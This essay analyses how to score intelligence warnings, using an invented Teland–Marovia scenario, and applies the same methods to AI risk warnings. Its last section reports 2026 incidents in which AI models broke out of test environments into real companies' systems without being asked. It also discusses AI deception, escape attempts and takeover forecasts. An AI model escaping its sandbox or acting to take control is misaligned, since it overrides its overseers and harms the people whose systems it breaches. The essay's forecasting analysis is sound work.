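Ikani's account of Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014 shows why one grade is not enough. In October 2013 the European Union's delegation in Moscow warned that Russia might use Crimea to respond if Ukraine signed an agreement with the EU. In January and February 2014 the EU's consulate in Crimea reported troop movements there. The EU has no intelligence collectors of its own and depends on what its members share. The annexation still came as a surprise, and Ikani grades the analysis as moderate.

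Delivery was a near success, because the warnings reached the right people, though rather late. The foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden, Radosław Sikorski and Carl Bildt, warned their colleagues in person at the council where EU governments decide foreign policy. The other governments' response was a significant failure. They saw both men as hawks on Russia, and several countries had energy interests to protect.

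Ikani also blames "cry-wolf syndrome", but there is little evidence for it. She names no earlier false alarm by Sikorski or Bildt. Sikorski complained that western Europeans had for 30 years treated his region as prejudiced against Russia, which sounds like distrust of his motives rather than a reaction to past false alarms.

The separate grades help identify what to fix. Better analysis would have done little for the EU in 2014 if ministers discounted anyone who warned them about Russia. The scheme is less useful for apparent false alarms. All three cases that Ikani grades in detail involve threats that came true, and grading the analysis requires knowing what the threat was. If Teland's service warned of an attack and none came, Ikani's examiner would have the same difficulty as the newspaper in judging the warning.

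A register of forecasts would provide some of the missing evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts enter each main judgment in a database when they submit a report. After a surprise, anyone could check whether the service had considered the event, when it first did so, and how likely it thought the event was.

### Scoring several levels of warning

Weather services often issue warnings at several levels, and a forecaster can be right about the danger but choose the wrong level. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, propose a way for Australia's Bureau of Meteorology to score such warnings. One of their examples is an invented town where the river floods a causeway at 3 metres, the area around a primary school at 4 metres and much of the town at 6 metres.

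The townspeople say how much worse a missed flood is than a false alarm at each height. They consider the two equally bad at 3 metres, but a miss three times as bad at 4 metres and four times as bad at 6 metres. The forecaster should therefore warn when the chance of a flood reaches 50 percent at 3 metres, 25 percent at 4 metres and 20 percent at 6 metres. The penalty for a false alarm is the threshold, and the penalty for a miss is 1 minus the threshold, so at 6 metres the penalties are 0.2 and 0.8. Because mistakes at greater heights matter more, the town multiplies the penalties at the three heights by 1, 3 and 10.

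Teland could do the same. Suppose it sets thresholds of 20 percent for a border raid or anything worse and 10 percent for an invasion. Suppose it also multiplies the invasion penalties by 5. The service now puts the chance of a raid at 24 percent and the chance of an invasion at 6 percent.

| Warning issued | Penalty if no attack comes | Penalty if a raid comes | Penalty if an invasion comes | Expected penalty |
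|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 0.51 |
| **Raid only** | 0.2 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.41 |
| **Raid and invasion** | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.61 |

The service does best by warning only of a raid, as the thresholds require. It would face a heavy penalty if the invasion came, but on average it gains nothing by exaggerating or keeping quiet. Unlike the Brier score, this method weights each kind of mistake by its seriousness, and the cabinet sets those weights in advance.

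Intelligence services could also define levels of attack as Taggart and Wilke do, so that each level includes everything worse. Suppose a service sees a 9 percent chance of a raid, a 9 percent chance that Marovia seizes a border town and a 9 percent chance of a full invasion. If it considers each separately and warns at 10 percent, it issues no warning, although the chance of some kind of attack is 27 percent. The method also requires a judgment at every level, so on the night of 6 October 2023 it would have made Israeli commanders, who were thinking about a small raid, also write down the chance of an invasion.

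Taggart and Wilke tested the scoring on a million simulated days of a heat-warning service. A forecaster who had good information and followed the thresholds scored 0.033, where lower is better. With the same information, a forecaster who warned too readily and one who warned too reluctantly each scored 0.035. One who followed the thresholds but had poorer information scored 0.098, and one who never warned scored 0.227. In this test, better information improved the score far more than perfectly placed thresholds did. However, the simulation moved the thresholds by only 5 to 10 percentage points and left out any loss of trust from false alarms.

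The score can also take lead time into account. In one of their examples, a storm two days away can be given only the lowest warning, and higher levels become available as it gets closer. Teland could separately score the warnings in force a month, a week and a day before each attack. A service that always recognised the danger only on the last morning would then score well for the final day and badly for the month before.

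### Objections to keeping score

Many analysts think scoring is impossible or harmful, pointing out that estimates are full of words like "probably". Lehner and colleagues showed that readers can turn such words into numbers, but Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest an easier way to score estimates. American estimates already use standard phrases ranked from "remote" to "almost certain", so an agency could count how often the events described by each phrase happen. Analysts could also privately record a numerical probability, as their Canadian counterparts did.

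Another objection is that nobody may ever learn what happened. Lehner and colleagues reply that every science has measurement errors, and that these do little harm if the people judging the outcome don't know what the forecast was. This works for many forecasts, but only if the errors are unbiased. Judgments about an enemy's intention are easier to confirm than to refute, because the intention usually stays secret when nothing happens. Teland's service can avoid this problem by forecasting a visible event by a fixed date, such as Marovian troops crossing the border before 31 October. However, a judge who doesn't know the forecast still can't correct for a warning that changed the outcome.

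Some analysts would rather have peers review the reasoning behind each estimate. Lehner and colleagues think such reviews help explain what went wrong in a single case, but they don't trust them as a measure of accuracy. In Tetlock's research, experts misremembered their own forecasts, recalling probabilities 10 to 15 percentage points closer to what later happened.

Analysts say early warnings have to be less accurate, because a service that waits until it is confident will warn too late. Scoring does not penalize an early warning for this lower accuracy if the warning states how likely the event is.

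Another objection is that scores would damage careers. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the present system already does so, since a good analyst who gets one big question wrong has no record to point to. They also think warning analysts have a reason to exaggerate to get attention, and that leaders discount their warnings without knowing how much they should. With a published record, leaders would know how much to discount warnings, and analysts would have less reason to exaggerate.

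This is persuasive, but it assumes that managers will use the scores sensibly. An analyst can lower an average Brier score by adding easy forecasts, such as that Marovia will not attack a distant country with which it has no quarrel. The score rewards honest probabilities but not the choice of hard questions. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that independent raters judge beforehand how predictable each event is, and that managers mark which forecasts matter most. Having someone other than the analyst choose the questions would be safer still.

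A record could also protect a service from the cry-wolf effect. Lehner and colleagues imagine a policymaker who asks why anyone should trust analysts who were misleading last time. The service could answer with a long record, but not with a review of that one case. For a cabinet that knew nothing about its source, three false alarms lowered the chance that the next warning was true from 27.5 to 10.7 percent. If the cabinet had a record of 116 alarms, 18 of them real, three more false alarms would lower it only from 15.5 to 15.1 percent. No service will ever have 116 alarms about a single enemy, but within a few years it could have several hundred forecasts of lesser events.

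## Scoring a warning that changed the outcome

An analyst in Teland issues 100 warnings. Each one puts the chance of attack at 60 percent if the government does nothing, and each estimate is exactly right. Leaders act on 80 of the warnings, which cuts the chance of attack to 10 percent in those cases, and ignore the other 20. Eight attacks follow the warnings they acted on and 12 follow the ones they ignored, for a total of 20.

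An examiner who compares the stated probabilities with the outcomes would give the analyst a Brier score of

(20 × 0.4² + 80 × 0.6²) ÷ 100 = 0.32

A colleague who privately said 20 percent every time would get

(20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.2²) ÷ 100 = 0.16

Lower scores are better, so the colleague appears to be a much better forecaster than the analyst, even though the analyst was right every time. The analyst even did worse than someone who always said 50 percent, who would score 0.25.

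The colleague's forecast was accurate only because leaders acted on the analyst's warnings. If they had ignored all 100, there would have been 60 attacks, and the colleague would have scored 0.40.

Old files can mislead new analysts in the same way. An analyst who looked up these 100 cases would find that attacks followed 20 percent of them and might take that as the base rate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that estimates learned from pooled records, ignoring what people did in each case, fail when people respond differently. If a new cabinet acted on only 40 of every 100 such warnings, attacks would follow 40 percent of them.

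### Separate forecasts for action and inaction

The analyst can avoid this problem by giving two conditional forecasts, each of which states a probability for a given response. Here they would be 60 percent if the government does nothing and 10 percent if it mobilises. The examiner then scores each forecast only in the cases where its condition held. For the ignored warnings, the analyst's score is

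(12 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.6²) ÷ 20 = 0.24

| | Analyst | Colleague who always says 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **20 ignored warnings, 12 attacks** | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| **80 warnings acted on, 8 attacks** | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **All 100 warnings** | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The analyst now has the better score in both groups. The pair of forecasts is also more useful to a cabinet, which can compare the two to judge how much mobilising would help.

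Medicine has a close parallel. *Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) used records of 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for liver transplants. On average, its models put the three-year risk of dying or leaving the list because of worsening health at 54.1 percent without a transplant and 11.7 percent with one.

A mobilisation is harder to define than a transplant. If an analyst does not specify in the forecast how many brigades count as mobilising, they can explain away any attack by saying that the response was too weak.

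### The warnings that leaders ignore

Ignored warnings can be used to score forecasts of what will happen without a response only if they resemble the other warnings, and leaders usually ignore the ones they find weakest. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of attack without a response at 60 percent in each of 100 cases, when it is really 70 percent in 80 of them and 20 percent in the other 20. The forecast is right on average. But leaders can see that the evidence is thin in the 20 weak cases and ignore those warnings, so the forecast is scored only on cases where the real chance was 20 percent.

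Four attacks follow the ignored warnings. On those cases, the analyst scores 0.32 and the colleague 0.16, the same as before the repair. The analyst deserves some of this penalty for not noticing which cases were weak. But the examiner would also wrongly conclude that the analyst exaggerates threats in general.

Keogh and van Geloven address this problem by giving more weight to the kinds of case that seldom go untreated. Suppose half of the 100 warnings rest on an agent's report and half on satellite pictures alone. Without a response, attacks would follow 80 percent of the warnings based on an agent's report and 40 percent of those based on satellite pictures alone.

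| | Warnings | Ignored | Attacks after ignored warnings | Estimated attacks if leaders had ignored all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent's report** | 50 | 5 | 4 | 40 |
| **Satellite pictures alone** | 50 | 15 | 6 | 20 |

The figure of 60 percent was correct, although it looks too high because attacks followed only 10 of the 20 ignored warnings. Each ignored warning from an agent has to count as ten warnings, and each one from satellite pictures as three and a third. With these weights, the estimate is 60 attacks in 100 cases.

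In Keogh and van Geloven's simulations, scoring only the untreated patients made a sound model look no better than assigning everyone the average risk. Weighting recovered the true score. When the researchers deliberately broke the method's assumptions, the weighted score was still closer to the true score than the unweighted one in 58 of 64 comparisons.

The method works only if leaders ignore at least a few warnings of every kind. If they act on every strong warning, as in the earlier example, no weighting can show what would have happened without that action. The files must also record whatever influenced the leaders' decisions, including a reassuring telephone call from a foreign leader. There are so few cases that one more attack after an ignored report from an agent would raise the estimate from 60 to 70 percent.

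### A reason to exaggerate

Conditional scoring can also tempt analysts to inflate the no-action forecast. If leaders always act on a figure of 90 percent, an analyst who says 90 instead of 60 can be sure that nobody will test the forecast. An article in The Defense Post proposes recording the chance of attack before anyone intervenes. It also proposes that agencies use such figures to argue for funding, which would make the temptation stronger.

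Researchers have met this problem in decision markets, which pay people to forecast the result of each option before someone chooses one. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), Chen and colleagues proved that such a market strictly rewards honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen. To meet that condition, Teland's cabinet would have to ignore a few warnings at random. If it ignored one in 20, it could expect two or three extra attacks per 100 warnings, far too many to accept for the sake of honest scores.

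The 2021 paper suggests a milder substitute. In its model, people report separately without knowing what the others will say, so nobody can be sure which decision will follow. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty serves the same purpose as a random choice. Teland could ask several agencies for separate forecasts, although this would help little if each knew its own alarm was enough to make the cabinet act.

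### Other ways to test the forecast

Teland could instead score its analysts on facts that the cabinet's decision cannot change, such as whether Marovia's guns had a full load of ammunition on the day of the warning. The date matters because Marovia might load its guns a week later only in reaction to Teland's mobilisation. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that, besides predictions, agencies can score estimates of existing facts, such as the American judgment in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme.

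This measures how well analysts read an opponent's forces. It can miss a complete misjudgment of the opponent's intentions. In early 2022, for example, French and German officials accepted the reports of Russian troops around Ukraine but doubted that Russia would invade.

Good and bad forecasters are also harder to tell apart when the fact they forecast is only loosely connected to the attack. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) simulates forecasts of a signal that matches the true outcome two-thirds of the time. With such a signal, someone who thinks an attack is 60 percent likely should give the signal a 53 percent chance, and someone who thinks an attack is 20 percent likely should give it 40 percent. If 60 percent is right, the gap between their expected Brier scores is 0.16 when they are scored on the attack but about 0.02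 when they are scored on the signal.

An opponent's records are better evidence of intention. Even so, historians can rarely be certain what would have happened without the response, so the examiner may have to score a probability. Suppose a historian thinks there was an 80 percent chance that Marovia would have attacked. The examiner can weight the score for an attack by four-fifths and the score for a month without one by one-fifth, which gives the 60 percent forecast a score of 0.20. Squaring the gap between 60 and 80 percent would give 0.04, which is better than the forecast could have scored whether Marovia attacked or not.

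Archives tend to open only after a government has fallen, so an agency that relied on them would learn most about its forecasts of enemies that have since been defeated.

A faster test uses cases where something unrelated to the threat stopped the response, such as a storm that grounded transport aircraft. Analysts can then compare the forecast of what would happen without action with what did happen, knowing that leaders did not hold back because the warning seemed weak. Historians know about Sas's mislaid telegram of April 1940 and the unopened email to the Gaza Division in October 2023 because attacks followed, so such cases are a biased sample. Nobody investigates a lost warning when no attack follows, so an agency would have to log every blocked response when it happened.

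The obstacle may also affect the threat. Marovia may attack because it sees that a rail strike has paralysed Teland's army, and an opponent may attack on a holiday because offices are empty. Such cases are also rare. If an agency had five of them and correctly forecast a 60 percent chance of attack in each, it would still see one attack or none about 9 percent of the time.

Reviewers who do not know the outcome can score any warning, including one that leaders acted on, by judging whether its conclusion followed from the evidence available at the time. The simplest way to keep them from knowing the outcome is to have them finish before the forecast's deadline, since they would recognise any famous case afterwards.

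But reviewers may share the analysts' mistaken assumptions. An Israeli panel that accepted the Concept in September 1973 could have given high marks to an estimate that Egypt would not attack. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn that analysts can follow every rule of good practice and still be inaccurate. Lehner and colleagues cite research on police interrogators, who are confident that they can spot liars but do no better than untrained students. An agency should therefore check whether its reviewers' grades predict accuracy on forecasts that nobody acted on before it trusts their grades on forecasts that led to action.

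### Looking for the effect in real forecasts

Lehner and colleagues argue that agencies should measure how far warnings change outcomes instead of assuming that the problem makes scoring impossible. Raters who do not know how accurate the forecasts were would sort them into those that clearly affected events, those that may have, and those that clearly did not. In the 100-warning example, sorting would reveal the effect, because attacks followed 10 percent of the warnings that leaders acted on and 60 percent of the rest. It would not remove the bias that arises because leaders do not ignore warnings at random.

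The study found no sign of the effect in its sample, but the forecasts came mostly from commercial publishers, so governments had little reason to change policy in response.

Famine warnings are better suited to studying how to score such warnings, because they are frequent and are meant to bring help. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) already uses a form of no-action estimate. Its count of people who need urgent food aid includes those who are not in crisis now but probably would be without help.

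*Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) compared the network's projections for 25 countries with what happened between 2009 and 2020. The projections were 84 percent accurate overall, but much less accurate for severe hunger, where they tended to be too pessimistic. This pattern appeared to be connected with differences in humanitarian response, as well as with climate and conflict.

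Projections of severe hunger tended to be too pessimistic, as one would expect if the warnings brought food. But Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action* reports that projections of mild hunger tended to be too optimistic, which aid can hardly explain. Forecasters who make their high projections too high and their low ones too low would produce both errors even if no aid arrived, so prevention probably accounts for only part of the pessimism.

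Comparing districts that received aid with districts that did not could help to show whether the aid prevented the predicted hunger or the warning was a false alarm. The comparison would be fair if the aid was missing because of a budget cut elsewhere, but not if fighting had blocked the roads, because the fighting would also make people hungrier.

### Performative prediction

Since 2020, machine-learning researchers have studied forecasts that change what they forecast under the name "performative prediction". *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster could allow for the reaction. If the outcome varies with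 the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still come true after it is published.

Suppose Teland's cabinet mobilises with a probability equal to whatever figure it hears. If the figure is p, the chance of attack is 60 percent minus 50 percent × p. The forecast that comes true satisfies

p = 0.6 − 0.5p

which gives p = 40 percent. The cabinet then mobilises four times in ten, and attacks follow 40 percent of the warnings. But if the analyst had reported the 60 percent chance of attack without a response, the cabinet would have mobilised more often, and attacks would have followed only 30 percent of the warnings. The forecast that comes true costs Teland ten more attacks per 100 warnings.

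A cabinet with a fixed threshold creates a different problem. Suppose it mobilises only when the forecast probability of attack is above 25 percent. If mobilising makes the actual probability 10 percent, and any other forecast leaves it at 60, then no forecast can match the probability that results from it.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can still achieve calibration, to within a small error, by choosing at random between forecasts. Teland's analyst would forecast slightly more than 25 percent in 70 percent of cases and 25 percent in the rest. Attacks would follow 25 percent of the warnings overall, so the forecasts would look well calibrated to anyone who treated the two figures as the same. But Teland would stay unprepared in 30 of every 100 identical crises. Perdomo stresses that such calibrated forecasts can be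 undesirable and may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

An agency should not require its warnings to come true after leaders have responded. Low forecast error is no better as a goal, because a forecaster can achieve it either by predicting existing conditions well or by pushing events towards an outcome that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. Through steering, a warning of war that was certain to provoke the war could earn a perfect Brier score.

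*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) addresses the conflict between forecasting accurately and steering people towards good outcomes. Its method is to learn how the outcome depends on both the decision and the case, which amounts to making conditional forecasts on a large scale.

These methods suit an organisation that can make many similar predictions and watch the results. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then help them. A district can revise its system and try again with the next class, but Teland's service cannot do the same with only about 14 alarms in ten years. The error in Perdomo's guarantee falls with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes four times as many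 cases.

The basic theory also assumes that people respond to each forecasting system as if it were the first, so it leaves out the cry-wolf effect and an opponent that learns how Teland reacts, although Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions that include memory. The research explains why the usual scores mislead and shows how to improve forecasts when data are plentiful, but it cannot establish what Marovia would have done in the one crisis where Teland mobilised.

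### A warning record

An agency can at least preserve the evidence an examiner would need. The form below uses the warning of 10 September as an example. Analysts complete their part before the cabinet meets, and nobody may change it afterwards. The cabinet secretary, rather than the service, records the response because the service has an interest in how it looks.

| Entry | Example | Who completes it, and when |
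|---|---|---|
| **Event and deadline** | At least 100 Marovian soldiers cross the border before 31 October | Analysts, before the cabinet meets |
| **Chance if Teland does nothing new** | 60% | Analysts, before the cabinet meets |
| **Chance if Teland responds, with the response defined** | 10% if it calls up 50,000 reservists and sends two brigades to the border within a week | Analysts, before the cabinet meets |
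| **Main evidence and its sources** | An agent's report, and satellite pictures of four divisions | Analysts, before the cabinet meets |
| **Present fact to check later** | 85% chance that at least three divisions have a full load of ammunition today | Analysts, before the cabinet meets |
| **What they expect to see if there is no plan to attack** | Ammunition returns to the depots by 25 September | Analysts, before the cabinet meets |
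| **Chance that the cabinet will respond** | 80% | Cabinet secretary, before the meeting |
| **Decision, reasons and other information ministers had** | Full mobilisation; ministers doubted a Marovian assurance | Cabinet secretary, the same day |
| **Anything that blocked or delayed the response** | A rail strike held up one brigade for two days | Cabinet secretary, as it happens |
| **When Marovia could first have noticed** | 10 September, from the public announcement | Cabinet secretary, within a week |
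| **Quality of the reasoning** | Sound, but too reliant on one agent | Outside reviewers, before the deadline |
| **Outcome** | No crossing | A judge who has not seen the probabilities, on 31 October |
| **Later evidence of Marovia's intentions** | None yet | Historians, as records appear |

The examiner can combine the three main probabilities into an overall forecast:

80% × 10% + 20% × 60% = 20%

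This forecast applies whatever the cabinet decides, so the examiner can always score it. It is also a weak check on exaggeration. If the analysts had written 90 percent instead of 60, the overall forecast would have been 26 percent, and exaggerating like this over many warnings would have made their score slightly worse.

The service should also complete its part of the form when it considers a warning and decides not to send it. Otherwise the record will contain only the threats that seemed serious enough to report, and nobody will be able to tell whether the service set its threshold too high. Ministers may object to recording their reasons, since an inquiry could use them after an attack. Keeping the forms secret for a fixed period might persuade ministers to write down their real reasons, which the examiner needs to correct for the warnings they ignored.

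## Warnings about the dangers of AI

Since 2019, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly warned that their own systems are dangerous or soon will be, and critics have repeatedly called these warnings false alarms. The warnings have covered harms ranging from spam to human extinction. Few included both a date and a probability, so most would be hard to enter in a warning record like Teland's.

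### GPT-2

In February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write several paragraphs of believable text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement, said that people could use such a system to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full one. It said it was not sure this was the right decision and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

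Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academic language researchers mostly reacted badly, and that one complaint was that OpenAI only wanted media attention. The digital-rights group EFF saw risks in hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

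Withholding the model may have prevented some misuse, but the evidence for this is weak. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an independent researcher who announced he would publish his. Nobody had published a full-size copy by August, so spammers who could not build one had to wait. But readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version released in August (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), so the last three months of delay held back very little. If the delay had been preventing a wave of abuse, abuse should have risen after the full release in November, and anyone who says the delay worked would need to show that rise.

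Critics sometimes cite GPT-2 as a failed prophecy of doom, but its developers had warned only about fake and abusive text.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that this time staff still at the company agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that more senior employees were more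 concerned.

*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official rejected the warning. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

Other critics argue that warnings about AI's dangers help to sell it. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) says that if AI can wipe out civilisation, customers will assume it can handle their work emails, though it accepts that the risk may also be real. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic had released an advertisement in July implying that AI could kill everyone.

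Talk of extinction may also distract from present harms. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that it pushes aside dangers such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies. Tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives point to future catastrophes. Kayser-Bril argues that this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and lets AI companies claim that only they can control the technology. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes both criticisms.

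Some critics of the companies share their fears. The Center for AI Safety, which has also warned of extinction, objects in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that Anthropic describes the danger of AI and then races to build it first.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey led by Katja Grace, who argued that 99 false alarms could be worth accepting for one warning of a real danger. Most of the 1,580 AI researchers surveyed were academics without company ties, and more than half of all respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Alexander adds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was already discussing the danger in 2013, years before the company existed. Coxon gave up shares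 he would have received two months later.

This is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the fear. It is a weaker answer to Serazio, because a company can believe a warning and still profit from publicising it. It also does not show that the fear is correct. AI researchers read one another's work, so their agreement is not 1,580 independent pieces of evidence.

People who suspect a company's motives should ignore its warning, but they should not take it as a sign of safety. Suppose a company would warn 90 percent of the time if its systems were dangerous and 80 percent of the time if they were not. Someone who put the chance of danger at 10 percent before hearing the warning should raise it only to about 11 percent. The original 10 percent risk still has to be addressed.

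### Which warnings have come true

| Warning | Made | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People could use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake or abusive text** | February 2019 | None | Passed without the event, as far as OpenAI could tell that November |
| **AI systems may do harm that nobody asked for** | Over many years | None | Borne out on a small scale |
| **AI will almost certainly increase cyberattacks** | January 2024 | January 2026 | Borne out, possibly late |
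| **AI will transform cyberattack and defence within months** | June 2026 | Unclear | Partly borne out |
| **Attackers could exploit software flaws of the kind Claude Mythos Preview finds** | April 2026 | None | Possibly averted, in part |
| **Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure** | November 2026 | November 2028 | Not yet due |
| **AI takeover within a year: about 10%** | November 2026 | November 2027 | Not yet due |
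| **AI takeover within three years: "high risk"** | November 2026 | November 2029 | Not yet due |
| **Human extinction within ten years: more than 10%** | September 2026 | September 2036 | Not yet due |

AI researchers had warned for years that a system might pursue a task by harmful means. In 2026, as Marks pointed out, models from several developers broke out of test environments and into the systems of real companies without being asked to. One target was the AI company Hugging Face. According to ABC News, the developers' poor test designs contributed to the break-ins. The break-ins are good evidence that the danger was real, but they fall far short of a takeover. The earlier warnings gave no date or probability, so they are little help in judging how well the researchers can forecast.

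In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It had predicted such a rise, but the one it reported began eight months after the two-year period ended. Checking whether the forecast came true on time would require figures for 2024 and 2025.

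In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries including Britain, said AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence in cyberspace within months. A rise in attacks from September fits that timing, but the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, so it is debatable whether AI has "transformed" attack. Early in November the head of the NCSC also warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in the coming months, but the rise reported later that month had already begun. The NCSC's more recent *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, a prediction that will be easier to check.

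A predicted harm should count as possibly averted only if there is evidence that a safeguard helped prevent it. The best candidate is Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview. In April, the company disclosed that this unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software (Ding 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). Anthropic restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the flaws.

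Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by the autumn, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and British officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Attackers cannot use a flaw on a machine whose owner has installed the repair, so the repairs removed some opportunities for attack. But the figures do not separate Glasswing's repairs from everyone else's, and criminals might never have found the same flaws. The attacks reported in November relied on old weaknesses, perhaps because repairs had closed off the new ones or because attackers didn't need them. Records of attackers trying a flaw after its repair would help show which explanation is right.

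OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training after the break-ins. Nobody has shown what that training would otherwise have produced, so it is not yet known whether the pauses averted anything.

Few warnings about AI have clearly failed to come true, partly because so few had deadlines. In March 2023 Elon Musk and many others signed an open letter that called for a pause in developing more powerful AI because of "profound risks to society and humanity". The companies carried on, so the years since then show what happens without a response, but they cannot confirm or refute the warning because the signatories did not say how likely a disaster was or when it would come.

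### Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a widely used method of training AI on human feedback, gave a more precise warning on 9 November 2026, when he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as powerless to stop them as one person would be against the US military. Christiano said that if development continued as fast as possible, the chance was "something like a coin flip".

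A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher than 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one-third chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year if nobody slowed down. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft.

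This is close to the pair of conditional forecasts that Teland's analysts would write. Nobody can call the three-year warning a false alarm before November 2029, and a first year without a takeover would be weak evidence against it. Suppose a minister thinks Christiano is as likely to be right as a sceptic who puts the first year's risk at 0.1 percent. After that year, the minister's confidence in Christiano should fall only from 50 to about 47 percent.

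### How far the military comparison holds

Analysts of AI risks have some of the same problems as military analysts. Both can observe preparations more easily than they can predict dates, and some listeners judge their warnings by the source's motives, as Stalin judged Churchill's. Both may also hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters, as the AI researchers surveyed by Caviola and colleagues did.

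But AI companies are building the thing they warn about, whereas Teland's intelligence service does not command the Marovian army. Anthropic could reduce the danger from its own systems by stopping work on them. Marks says that companies keep going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. A company may therefore believe its own warning and still keep building, but doing so gives outsiders a reason for suspicion that they would not have about a spy agency.

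AI forecasters also have no agreed base rate. Whaley could count how many of 162 military operations started late, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. Forecasters who compare AI with earlier inventions, such as railways, will start with a risk of extinction near zero, while those who compare it with the arrival of a more capable species will start much higher. They could not decide which comparison to use by collecting more data about either one.

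An AI takeover might also be irreversible. Israel survived the surprise of 1973 and held an inquiry, but no one could hold one after human extinction. Anyone alive to check past extinction warnings will find that none came true, whether the annual risk was 0.1 percent or 10 percent. People therefore have to learn mostly from smaller incidents.

*The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems first deceived people and tried to escape in such small, unimpressive ways that researchers are now "inoculated against concern". Events in 2026 partly contradict this. The break-ins alarmed many researchers, and in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI laboratories called for tools that could slow automated AI development.

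Finally, the companies hold most of the evidence. Outsiders cannot check an unreleased model the way they could check for Russian troops near Ukraine in early 2022, when anyone could buy satellite pictures. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models, but it began as a place where companies could submit them voluntarily.

### When rivals suspect each other's warnings

AI companies also need to convince their competitors, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper, considers two rival laboratories whose private tests can warn them of danger. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

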